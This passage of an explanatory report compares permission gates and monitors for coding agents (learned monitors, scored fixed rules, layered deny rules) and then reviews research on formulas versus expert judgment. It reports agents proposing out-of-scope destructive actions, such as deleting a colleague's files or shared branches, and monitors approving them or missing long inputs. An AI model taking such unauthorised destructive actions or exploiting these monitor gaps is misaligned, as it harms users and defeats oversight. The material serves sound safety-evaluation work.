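| Separate guard, trained (Qwen3-14B) | 8.2% | 7.5% |

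Giving the agent the policy prevents most violations, but the agent still violates it in about one in seven tempting tasks. A separate guard is not necessarily better, as the untrained Qwen model shows. Training cut that model's misses by more than half but doubled its false alarms. The trained guard let through 2.25 percentage points fewer violations than Claude Haiku 4.5 and blocked 2.25 points more harmless tasks, so the difference may mostly reflect greater strictness. However, on applications from groups not used in training, it let through fewer violations and blocked fewer harmless tasks than Haiku.

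Some of the gain came from blocking violations that the untrained guard had already flagged. The guard could mark a call for verification instead of blocking it, and the untrained model often did so with real violations. Training still helps if the gate also blocks every call marked for verification, but much less. Under this stricter rule, violations run in 3.2% of tempting tasks with the untrained guard and 3.0% with the trained one, and the gate blocks 14.6% and 12.5% of harmless tasks, respectively.

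The results are better evidence on how to build a monitor than on whether to choose one over fixed rules. Shang and colleagues used ordinary code to check their labels, so code could have enforced the same policies. They recommend the trained guard for policies not yet written as code, and they did not compare it with a complete set of coded checks. The guard also transferred poorly to a multi-agent benchmark, where it interrupted 12 of 18 harmless runs, though it had about 15 chances per run to raise a false alarm.

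### When the user has not said enough

The conversation often doesn't reveal what the user authorised, though the argument from intent assumes it does. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this assumption in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), using Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The benchmark's answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each task, but the requests often left part of that scope unstated. In one task, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. The key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the monitor approved.

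The monitors approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones, so there was no statistically significant evidence that the monitors could tell the two apart. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

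Yang and colleagues then added a sentence or so to each request, stating, for example, that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to one named component. They resubmitted the same recorded actions.

| Monitor | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
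|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The monitors became both safer and less obstructive, which a change in strictness alone could not achieve. They can apply a user's limits fairly well when the user states them. The agents could too, and proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated.

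When the user left out a restriction, Codex's monitor approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and intent. The two findings are compatible, since a stronger model can interpret a request more accurately but cannot recover a restriction that is missing from it.

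How much the monitors are at fault is debatable. The benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous, and no reader could have inferred every rule in the answer key. But a monitor that treats everything the agent chose as unauthorised, as auto mode's prompt requires, should still have stopped many of these actions. Claude Code's monitor was also inconsistent. In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions with the original requests, it approved 13, 10 and 16.

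Some errors that remained after users stated the scope came from the design of the gates. Codex's monitor rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run it gave 76 of the 84 actions a low authorisation rating, yet approved 16 of the 30 it rated only medium risk. The gate let a small expected harm make up for missing permission, which may be reasonable for a temporary file but not for a colleague's work.

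Other errors occurred because the monitor could not see the information it needed. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and the owner's name appears only in the output of an earlier query. In a test of nine models with a common procedure, the monitors missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellages when they had the stated scope but no tool outputs, and 4% when they had both. Without a stated scope, tool outputs did not reduce misses overall. Anthropic's decision to remove tool outputs therefore does more harm when users are precise about what the agent may act on.

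Scope statements this precise also support the case for fixed rules, since ordinary code could compare a file's owner with "Alex" and never get it wrong. But somebody would have to write that check before the task began and connect it to the right records. A learned monitor can immediately base a decision on a sentence the user adds to the request, though it will make some errors.

### Auto mode becomes the default

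Anthropic first offered auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, after a study in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode may have reduced such harm, but people who choose manual approval may do different work, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

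By late 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations with special settings for health data. According to Anthropic, the monitor is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It also receives some facts collected by ordinary code. For example, Claude Code checks the repository for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and reports the result to the monitor.

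Anthropic has also written down a narrower standard of consent. A user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" permits nothing until the user says which branch. One approval normally covers one action. The stricter standard addresses the mistakes Anthropic found in March. But Yang and colleagues tested a recent version of Claude Code, so the standard probably doesn't stop the monitor from approving too much when a request is vague.

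Anthropic now sorts the monitor's instructions into four levels. "Hard deny" rules, which by default cover sending private data to outsiders, apply even if the user consents. "Soft deny" rules cover destructive actions, but a listed exception or a specific request from the user can override them. All four levels are still written in prose that a model interprets.

A limit that a user states in conversation is weaker still. If the user writes "don't push", the monitor blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But it has to find that message again at every check, and the message can be lost if Claude Code compresses the older part of a long conversation. Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a fixed deny rule, which Claude Code checks before it consults the monitor.

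## The case for a learned model that scores and a fixed rule that decides

The third view splits each decision between a model and fixed code. The model answers narrow questions about the proposed action, such as "does this permanently delete data?", and ordinary code turns the answers into a verdict. This differs from running a fixed deny rule before a learned monitor, where the rule blocks the actions it matches and the monitor decides on the rest.

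### Scoring, deciding and layering

Scoring an action means estimating how likely it is to fit a description. Deciding means using such estimates, along with any facts that code can look up, to choose between allow, block and ask. Auto mode's monitor does both at once, reading a policy and returning a verdict. Beno separates them. Each of its rules pairs a description of an action with a decision. A model scores how likely an action is to fit the description, and code applies the decision.

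Separating the scoring from the decision makes the decision rule as easy to inspect as any other short program. A team can log which score crossed which threshold, and can move the threshold without retraining the model. Another argument comes from psychology, where researchers found that experts are often better at judging separate facts than at combining them.

Layering means running several gates in sequence, any of which may use scores. A layer that can only block makes the whole system stricter, but one that can allow an action lets it skip every later layer, as Claude Code's narrow allow rules do. Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a destructive argument through without the monitor checking it, and offers a setting that suspends these rules for shell commands.

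*Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the code change that introduced OpenAI's first reviewer for Codex, set a fixed threshold for approval. Codex approved a request automatically only if the model's risk score was below 80, and it treated a timeout or a malformed answer as a refusal. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a later version that returns separate fields for risk, authorisation, outcome and rationale, so the model now seems to supply the verdict as well as the ratings.

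In Yang and colleagues' test, Codex's monitor approved some out-of-scope actions that it had given a low authorisation rating. One line of code refusing every action with that rating would have stopped them. It would also have stopped any harmless actions with the same rating, and nobody has reported how many there would be.

### The branch deletion in three lines

Suppose a scoring model reads the user's messages and the proposed command, and gives a probability for each of two questions:

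- **A:** Does this command delete a branch on a server?
- **B:** Did the user ask to delete this particular branch from the server?

The code then applies three lines in order:

1. If A is below 0.5, allow.
2. If B is at least 0.9, allow.
3. Otherwise, ask the user.

The scores below are invented for illustration.

| User's message | Proposed command | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clean up old branches" | `git branch -d fix/cart-total` | 0.03 | 0.05 | Allow |
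| "clean up old branches" | `git push origin --delete fix/cart-total` | 0.98 | 0.20 | Ask |
| "clean up old branches" | `git push origin :fix/cart-total` | 0.95 | 0.20 | Ask |
| "delete fix/cart-total from the server" | `git push origin --delete fix/cart-total` | 0.98 | 0.97 | Allow |
| "leave fix/cart-total alone" | `git push origin --delete fix/cart-total` | 0.98 | 0.01 | Ask |

A denylist entry for `--delete` would miss the command with the colon, but a model trained on git usage should recognise it as a deletion. The gate also distinguishes a vague request from a specific one. A real gate would have more questions, and an action would have to meet the threshold for each.

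The model could still wrongly classify "clean up old branches" as consent and score B at 0.93. The gate would then delete the shared branch, which is the kind of error Anthropic found in auto mode. The team can make the gate depend less on that score. If line 2 also required the branch's name to appear in the user's message, "clean up old branches" could never authorise the deletion, whatever the score. A request to leave that branch alone would pass the name check, but the low score for B would stop the command. For an even stricter gate, the team could remove line 2 and have the gate ask about every deletion on the server, including those the user explicitly requested.

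### Beno's test of 22 decision models

This design depends largely on how well models answer the narrow questions. Beno tested 22 "decision models" and, for comparison, two general language models. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of questions, and returns a probability for each question without generating text. TypeSafe released the first of the 22, Jev, in September 2026.

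Users' real tool calls were private, so the test used 2,643 synthetic ones from 106 scenarios, such as cleaning up a repository or deploying to production. Many calls looked harmful but were harmless, such as a dry run of a deletion, a move to the trash, or a deletion command quoted in a note. GPT-6 wrote the calls and labelled them against 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled them again without seeing the first labels, and the two agreed on 99.9%. Beno sealed a holdout of 1,108 calls from 44 scenarios before running any model. The main results cover the 23 rules that describe something to block or ask about and that a model can judge from the call alone.

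Beno compared one-sentence definitions of these rules with longer versions that added examples and counterexamples. For the rule on permanent deletion, one example was emptying a file to zero bytes, and one counterexample was moving a file to the trash. Deleting a branch with `git push --delete` was also a counterexample, because a separate rule covers it. With only a one-sentence definition, two sensible readers could disagree about what counts as permanent deletion.

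The long version made the newest Jev model better on every measure:

| Jev 1.14 on the holdout | One-sentence rules | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, rule by rule | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False positive rate, rule by rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| Harmful actions that no relevant rule flagged | 3.1% | 1.3% |

One model was withdrawn before Beno could make this comparison. Recall rose for all of the other 23, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 22 of them interrupted fewer harmless actions. Making a gate stricter normally raises both recall and interruptions, so the models must have become better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones.

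One possible explanation is that the examples gave the models a list of commands to match, which would make the gate a slow and expensive denylist. To test this, Beno replaced the names of commands, options and tools in the examples with descriptions of what they do. The recall of the ten strongest models changed by at most half a point, although Beno had expected the gains to shrink. Six weaker models lost between 2 and 10 points. The strong models apparently already knew what the commands did and needed to learn which actions each rule covered. The descriptions kept some telling words, such as "push" and "reset", so the test does not rule out word matching entirely.

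Beno also wrote the boundaries as ordinary paragraphs. Three strong models did about as well with the paragraphs as with the lists, but a weaker one lost 6.4 points. On 320 new calls from 16 scenarios written after the first experiments, the long rules raised Jev 1.14's recall from 84.6% to 95.6% and reduced the number of harmless actions it interrupted from 15 to 4 out of 60.

The 98.2% comes from synthetic calls that models wrote and labelled, so it doesn't estimate how many harmful actions the gate would catch in real use. Before the test, a person reviewed labels only in the development set. The labels also followed the same detailed boundaries as the long rules, so a model given the short rules could lose points for a reasonable interpretation. The gain therefore partly measures how well the extra text explained those boundaries. That is still useful, because a team writing a policy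 wants the gate to apply the boundaries the team intended.

Beno also has a commercial interest in the result, having built the gate for a product called Agent Approve and chosen Jev 1.14 as its main model. The dataset and rule texts are public, so others can repeat the test.

Jev 1.14 took a median of 120 milliseconds to answer all the questions about an action and cost $0.46 per thousand requests. That is fast enough to check every action, though far slower than NOMOS, which takes microseconds. Long inputs were a bigger problem than speed. When Beno cut 20 very long actions to their first 16 kilobytes, the recall of ten models fell from 100% to 65.2%. Changing the rule text can't fix this, because a model can't recognise a harmful command in a part of the script it never receives.

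### Logic, code and a language model with the same facts

Beno varied the model and the rule text but didn't compare ways of making the final decision. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three, giving each the same structured facts. The first was a set of logic rules from which a solver derives a verdict, the second was Python code with hand-written checks and risk scores, and the third was a language model, gpt-oss-120b, with a written policy in its prompt.

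In the first test, the deciders had to reject malicious tools before an agent could use them. The researchers made eight malicious variants of open-source tools without changing the tools' descriptions. One variant, for example, was a document converter that secretly sends the documents elsewhere. The other eight tools were harmless. The deciders received more evidence at each step.

| Evidence available | Logic rules: correct out of 16 | Python code | Language model |
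|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's own description | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plus a record of its system calls | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Plus its effects in trial runs | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Plus an analysis of its source code | 13 | 11 | 13 |

No decider did better than chance when given only the tools' descriptions, and all three did equally well when given the results of trial runs. Source code revealed more of the malicious behaviour, but it also revealed powerful functions in harmless tools, and the Python decider rejected five of the eight harmless tools. These scores slightly overstate the deciders' accuracy, because admitting a harmless tool with restrictions counted as correct. Even at their best, the logic rules restricted every harmless tool.

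The second test is closer to gating an agent's actions. It had 20 scenarios, eight of them with several steps. In one kind of workflow, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each step is acceptable alone, but together they can send private records to an outside service. All three deciders judged all 20 correctly.

Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score mainly shows that each decider implemented the policy as intended. The results with a weakened policy are more informative. The language model got 15 of 20 scenarios right without the explicit rules in its prompt, even though it had the same facts. The Python code's score fell to 16 when they removed its checks on combinations of steps, and all four errors let a harmful workflow through.

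These small tests suggest that good facts and a complete policy matter more than whether code or a model applies the policy. They don't show that code decides more accurately than a model. The reasons to prefer code are that it needs less computation and that people can inspect its decisions. The language model needed about 2,700 tokens of input for each scenario, while the solver's running time was negligible.

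### Layers in deployed gates

OpenAI's own use of Codex shows how fixed rules can handle the clear cases and leave only the uncertain ones to a model. The network policy allows listed websites, blocks certain others, such as pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The reviewing model can give that approval. Administrators can also impose requirements that users cannot override, such as running Codex in a sandbox (OpenAI).

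If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI's documentation recommends adjusting the sandbox or adding narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. But the sandbox offers little protection when the reviewer wrongly approves a command, because approved commands can run outside it.

Claude Code has two kinds of absolute prohibition. Ordinary code enforces the fixed rules under `permissions.deny`, while the monitor interprets the sentences under `hard_deny`. A developer's own exceptions can override an organisation's soft denies but not its hard ones.

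In August 2026, Anthropic told users to leave auto mode or run the command themselves if they wanted an action that the built-in hard deny forbids. A team can add its own hard denies, but it loses the built-in one if its list omits the defaults.

A hard deny is therefore only as reliable as the model's recognition of the forbidden action. If a team wrote "never delete shared branches" as a hard deny, the monitor could apply it to `git push origin :branch` or to a deletion inside a script, but it might miss one. A fixed rule for `git push origin --delete` would stop that exact form every time but miss the others. A team can use both, since neither can allow an action the other blocks.

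Meta combines layers with scores in RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can go into its products without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how it works. RADAR judges finished changes instead of an agent's individual actions, so it has more time and more evidence than a gate in a coding agent. For most changes written by AI, it works as follows:

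1. Fixed rules exclude certain changes, such as those to open-source code or to code covered by financial reporting law. The automated source of the change must also be on an approved list, and some sources need a 60-day record with no production incidents.
2. A trained model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Code compares the score with a threshold. Trusted sources qualify if the change is among the safest 50% and others if it is among the safest 20%, though organisations within Meta can set their own limits.
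3. A language model reads the change and looks for signs of safety and risk. RADAR accepts the change only if the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk.

A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. Changes that pass are added after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's code. The added changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate for other changes, and engineers later reversed them at a third of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. A fairer test would randomly send some eligible changes to RADAR and others to human reviewers.

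The rates also use all reviewed changes as the denominator, including some that RADAR did not add. This could lower the rates by a factor of up to 1.6, which is too little to explain either gap. The figures show that RADAR can find a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents, but not that it reviews those changes better than people would.

Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The approval rate afterwards was 60.31%, and Adams and colleagues say safety did not get worse. But they don't report separate incident rates for before and after, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

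### Wrong scores and missing questions

People who want only fixed rules object that the model's errors still affect the decision through the scores. If the model gives a harmful command a score of 0.03, the code will let it through. Even with the long rules, Beno's seven best models failed to flag between 0.5% and 1.3% of harmful actions. The scores can also change over time. When Beno sent identical requests two weeks apart, the recall of two hosted models changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points. A gate that uses such a model can therefore give different answers for the same input, even though its final rule is fixed.

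Supporters of scoring can reduce this problem by asking the model only what code cannot find out. Code can look up who created a branch or whether a booking is less than 24 hours old, and models sometimes get such facts wrong, as Yu and colleagues found. A gate can also apply fixed prohibitions before it uses any score. But code cannot look up what a user meant by "old branches", so some errors will remain when the decision depends on intent.

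People who trust learned monitors complain instead that a fixed list of questions discards context. Beno's main test supports this complaint. The models saw the proposed call but not the user's request, which is also how the product worked at the time. The models were also told that a user's permission does not change what an operation is. The rule for deleting branches blocks by default, so that gate would stop `git push origin --delete fix/cart-total` even if the user had asked for the deletion. A question about consent, like B in the example, restores some of the context. Beno does not show how much including the user's request would improve the results.

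Somebody also has to think of each question in advance. If the questions cover only deletion, passwords and messages, the gate has no score for an agent that rents a hundred cloud servers to finish a job faster. An allowlist would block that action because nobody had approved it, and a learned monitor might flag it as something the user would object to. The scoring gate allows it unless its code requires approval for every action that no rule covers, which would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. A team could add a general question, such as "would the user object to this?", but the model would then have to assess the whole situation, and the gate would become a learned monitor with an adjustable threshold.

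## What studies found when formulas were tested against experts

Supporters of fixed rules and of scoring models both cite research much older than coding agents. Since the 1920s, researchers have tested simple formulas against experts on questions such as who will break parole, who will do well in a job and who has a blood clot. In most studies, the formula predicted at least as well as the expert. But few of those formulas resembled a denylist, and some of the medical evidence is much less favourable to formulas.

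### Meehl's question

The psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* by asking whether an expert's judgment or a formula built from past cases predicts outcomes more accurately. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) specifies that both must use the same fixed collection of facts about a case and choose from a small set of possible outcomes, and that the winner is whichever does better on average over many cases. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, which have no short list of answers. A gate's question, whether an action is harmful, has few enough possible answers for this comparison, but the facts are a conversation and a command instead of a row of test scores.

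In clinical judgment, as Meehl used the term, an expert such as a doctor, teacher or parole board member informally combines the facts of a case into a prediction. A mechanical method is any fully specified procedure that turns the facts into a prediction. An actuarial method is a mechanical method that relies on how often outcomes followed similar facts in past cases. Recht gives the income limit for a tax credit as an example of a rule that is mechanical but not actuarial. A denylist is also in this category, while the fitted risk score for deleting branches is both mechanical and actuarial.

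These terms describe how someone combines the facts, whatever kind they are. For example, an interviewer's impression of a candidate can go into a formula once the interviewer records it as a number.

### The parole study of 1928

The earliest comparison Meehl could find was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which released prisoners would commit further crimes. Burgess listed 21 yes-or-no factors, covering matters such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job. He gave each man one point for every factor in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

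Burgess also compared his tally with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. For this test, the tally predicted success for any man with at least ten points.

| Forecaster | Correct about men expected to keep parole | Correct about men expected to break it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |

Each figure is the share of a forecaster's predictions that came true. The first psychiatrist was wrong about 70% of the men he or she expected to fail. The table doesn't give false negative rates, the share of violators each forecaster missed. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the tally made a prediction for every man. If they used that answer for the hardest cases, the comparison makes them look more accurate than they were.

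Accounts of the study differ. Recht describes 1,000 men and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe three psychiatrists and 3,000 men from three prisons. They report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, a formula that anyone could work out on paper predicted one outcome about as well as trained psychiatrists did, and the other at least as well.

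Experts did not always predict better when they had more information. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation for predicting first-year grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

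### Three meta-analyses

Researchers have since combined the results of these studies in meta-analyses. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. In each study, the expert and the formula had to make predictions about the same people, and the expert had to have at least the facts that the formula used, though in most studies the expert had more. The researchers treated a study as favouring one side if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct.

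By this standard, 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 were close and eight favoured the expert. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, 33–47% of studies favoured the formula and 6–16% favoured the expert.

Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts did better, but the eight studies that favored experts had nothing obvious in common. They attribute these exceptions to chance and to the experts' extra information. Experience and professional training made little difference to how experts compared with formulas. However, the formulas ranged from a cut-off on a single measurement to pattern-recognition software, so the average does not describe any particular kind of formula.

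Nearly half the studies ended close to a tie between formulas and experts. Grove and Meehl would count a tie for the formula because formulas usually cost less. That is a fair reason to choose the formula, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate. A team choosing a gate might instead count a tie for the model if writing and maintaining rules costs more than calling it.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) did a similar analysis of predictions in mental health. Recht reports that the statistical method did better in 52% of 48 predictions, the two were about even in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%. Statistical methods were 13% more accurate on average. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

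In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and education. They used correlation to measure how closely predictions tracked outcomes, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
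| Promotion and career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information than the formula used. The formula still predicted job performance much better than they did, but it predicted poorly, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation between employees.

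Some of the formulas' lead also depends on a statistical correction. A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts a little worse for the next group. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though experts did not move ahead in either. The near tie in the last row is based on few students. In one of the studies behind it, with 38 students, faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

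### Equal weights

A fitted formula weights each fact based on past outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) examines how much those weights matter. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, put all the facts on a common scale and chose only the sign of each weight, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. In one version they drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each set of data. In another they made all the weights equal.

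The table gives correlations with the true outcome in four datasets about real people. The "model of the expert" is a formula that imitates the expert's judgments.

| Prediction | Expert | Model of the expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
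| First-year grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights beat the average expert in all four rows, and equal weights beat fitted ones in three. The last row is weak evidence about experts because Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with outcomes for only 23 of the 111 students.

A short calculation shows why the weights matter so little. Take two unrelated facts, X and Y, each scaled to have a variance of 1. One formula is X + 2Y and another is 2X + Y, so they disagree about which fact counts double. Their covariance is (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 4, and each has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5. The correlation between their predictions is

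4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.80.

The equal-weight formula, X + Y, correlates even more strongly with each of them. Its covariance with either is 3 and its variance is 2, so the correlation is 3 / √(2 × 5) = 0.95. Getting a sign wrong is much worse. The correlation between X + 2Y and X − 2Y is (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.60, so one formula tends to rank cases high where the other ranks them low.

The same thing happens with the earlier risk score for branch deletion, −4 + 2D + 3S − 3N (D for deleting something, S for a shared server, N for a target the user named). Replacing its weights with equal ones gives D + S − N. There are eight possible combinations of the three facts:

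| Equal-weight score | Fitted scores of the actions at that level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1, −2, −2 |
| 0 | −4, −4, −5 |
| −1 | −7 |

The simpler score ranks actions in the same order as the fitted score, except that it ties some actions the fitted score separates. It no longer corresponds to a probability of harm, so someone still has to decide which level should trigger a block.

Equal weights do best when there are few past cases. Dawes estimates that a formula needs 15 or 20 cases for each fact before fitted weights outperform equal ones. The data on grades covered 90 students and ten facts, or only nine students for each fact. The data on psychosis and neurosis covered 861 patients and 11 test scores, and fitted weights were clearly better. Grove and Meehl also found that weighted formulas did best across their studies. A team with few labelled agent actions could therefore start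 with equal weights and fit better ones once it has more.

The method also requires that each fact shift the prediction in the same direction whatever the other facts are, and that someone know which facts to include. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in choosing the right facts, after which a person only has to add them up.

### A formula that imitates the expert

The second column of figures in Dawes's table comes from formulas fitted to people's judgments, without using true outcomes. In the study of psychosis and neurosis, published in 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinical psychologists the test scores of the 861 patients. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgments and then used it in place of the psychologist. According to Dawes, the formula predicted the later diagnosis better than the psychologist it imitated in 26 of the 29 cases.

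The formula can beat the expert without knowing anything more, because it applies the expert's usual weights in the same way to every patient, which the expert doesn't do. The average gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31. It was larger for the student judges in Illinois, whose grade predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, compared with 0.50 for their models. Each of those judges did worse than their own model.

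The experts evidently knew which direction each fact pointed, but their weights added little beyond that. Dawes's formulas used random weights that kept those directions. The experts' weights beat them only slightly for psychosis and neurosis and lost in the other three rows. This complicates the usual reading, that a formula based on an expert's judgments captures the expert's wisdom and removes the inconsistency.

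Dawes knew of one published study in which experts beat the formulas that imitated them. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas 72%. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling some very uneven financial ratios, and found that 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they imitated. The reversal shows that this kind of result can depend on how the analyst prepares the data. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than either the officers or the formulas.

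### Gathering facts and combining them

In a 1966 review, the psychologist Jack Sawyer separated measuring from combining, two steps in prediction that a comparison of "experts" with "formulas" can blur. A person can measure by judgment, as in an interview, or with a standard test, and a person or a formula can then combine the measurements. On this view, an expert's observations can be useful even when the expert's overall prediction isn't. Kuncel and colleagues similarly conclude from the later reviews that people collect information effectively but combine it less well.

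Dawes describes a 1972 study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival. The test was somewhat unfair to the doctors, because they had rated severity while the formula was fitted to survival, but it does show that their observations contained information that was missing from their overall ratings.

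In a 1941 study, Wittman used a formula to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The formula combined 30 ratings, some of them matters of record, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others highly interpretive judgments of character. She set the weights by her own judgment, drawing on earlier research. Averaged over 343 patients, the formula's predictions were about 81% correct and the psychiatric staff's about 45%, according to figures that Grove and Meehl read from her graph. The staff also judged the results of the therapy, which probably raised their own score.

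Of these early studies, Wittman's most resembles a gate in which a model scores each action and a fixed rule determines whether it is allowed. The inputs to Wittman's formula required interpretation, and people set its weights by hand. The study supports using a formula to combine ratings, but it doesn't show that the formula would have worked without skilled raters.

The division of work can also help when people disagree about values. In 1974, Denver's police wanted bullets that would stop an attacker more reliably, but opponents feared worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The bullet they selected this way stopped attackers more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people, and the city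 council accepted it. Equal weights only partly explain this result because, as Dawes notes, any set of weights would have picked one of the same eight bullets, the only ones that were not worse than some other bullet overall.

### Diagnostic rules in medicine

Medical diagnosis is a harder test for formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies that compared doctors with statistical rules on the same patients, with 46 comparisons across 13 conditions. The rules had to be tested on patients whose records had not been used to create them. For each method, the review examined how many patients were judged free of the disease and how many of those patients actually had it.

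In 36 of the comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in nine of these the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons. It missed fewer in two, but only by flagging more healthy people. No rule did better than doctors on both measures.

The largest study covered 8,138 emergency patients whom doctors suspected of having a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. About 7% had one. The study counted a doctor as clearing a patient if the doctor put the probability of a clot below 15%. The PERC rule cleared a patient only if none of its warning signs was present.

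| | Doctors | PERC rule |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 29% | 4% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 75% |
| Patients cleared | 67% | 24% |
| Cleared patients who had a clot | 3.0% | 1.3% |

At these rates, the rule would catch about 140 more clots among these patients than the doctors would, and flag about 3,300 more people without one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed clot is and how much further tests cost. The table doesn't show that the rule is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, since the doctors might also have caught more clots if they had cleared only patients whose risk they put below 5%.

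Sanders and colleagues attribute most differences of this kind to the threshold. Another study, of 607 patients, tested the Wells score, a points system for lung clots, at two thresholds. When the score cleared only patients with fewer than two points, it missed 21% of clots and flagged 43% of patients without clots. When it cleared everyone with four points or fewer, it missed 41% and flagged 22%, close to the doctors' 46% and 24%.

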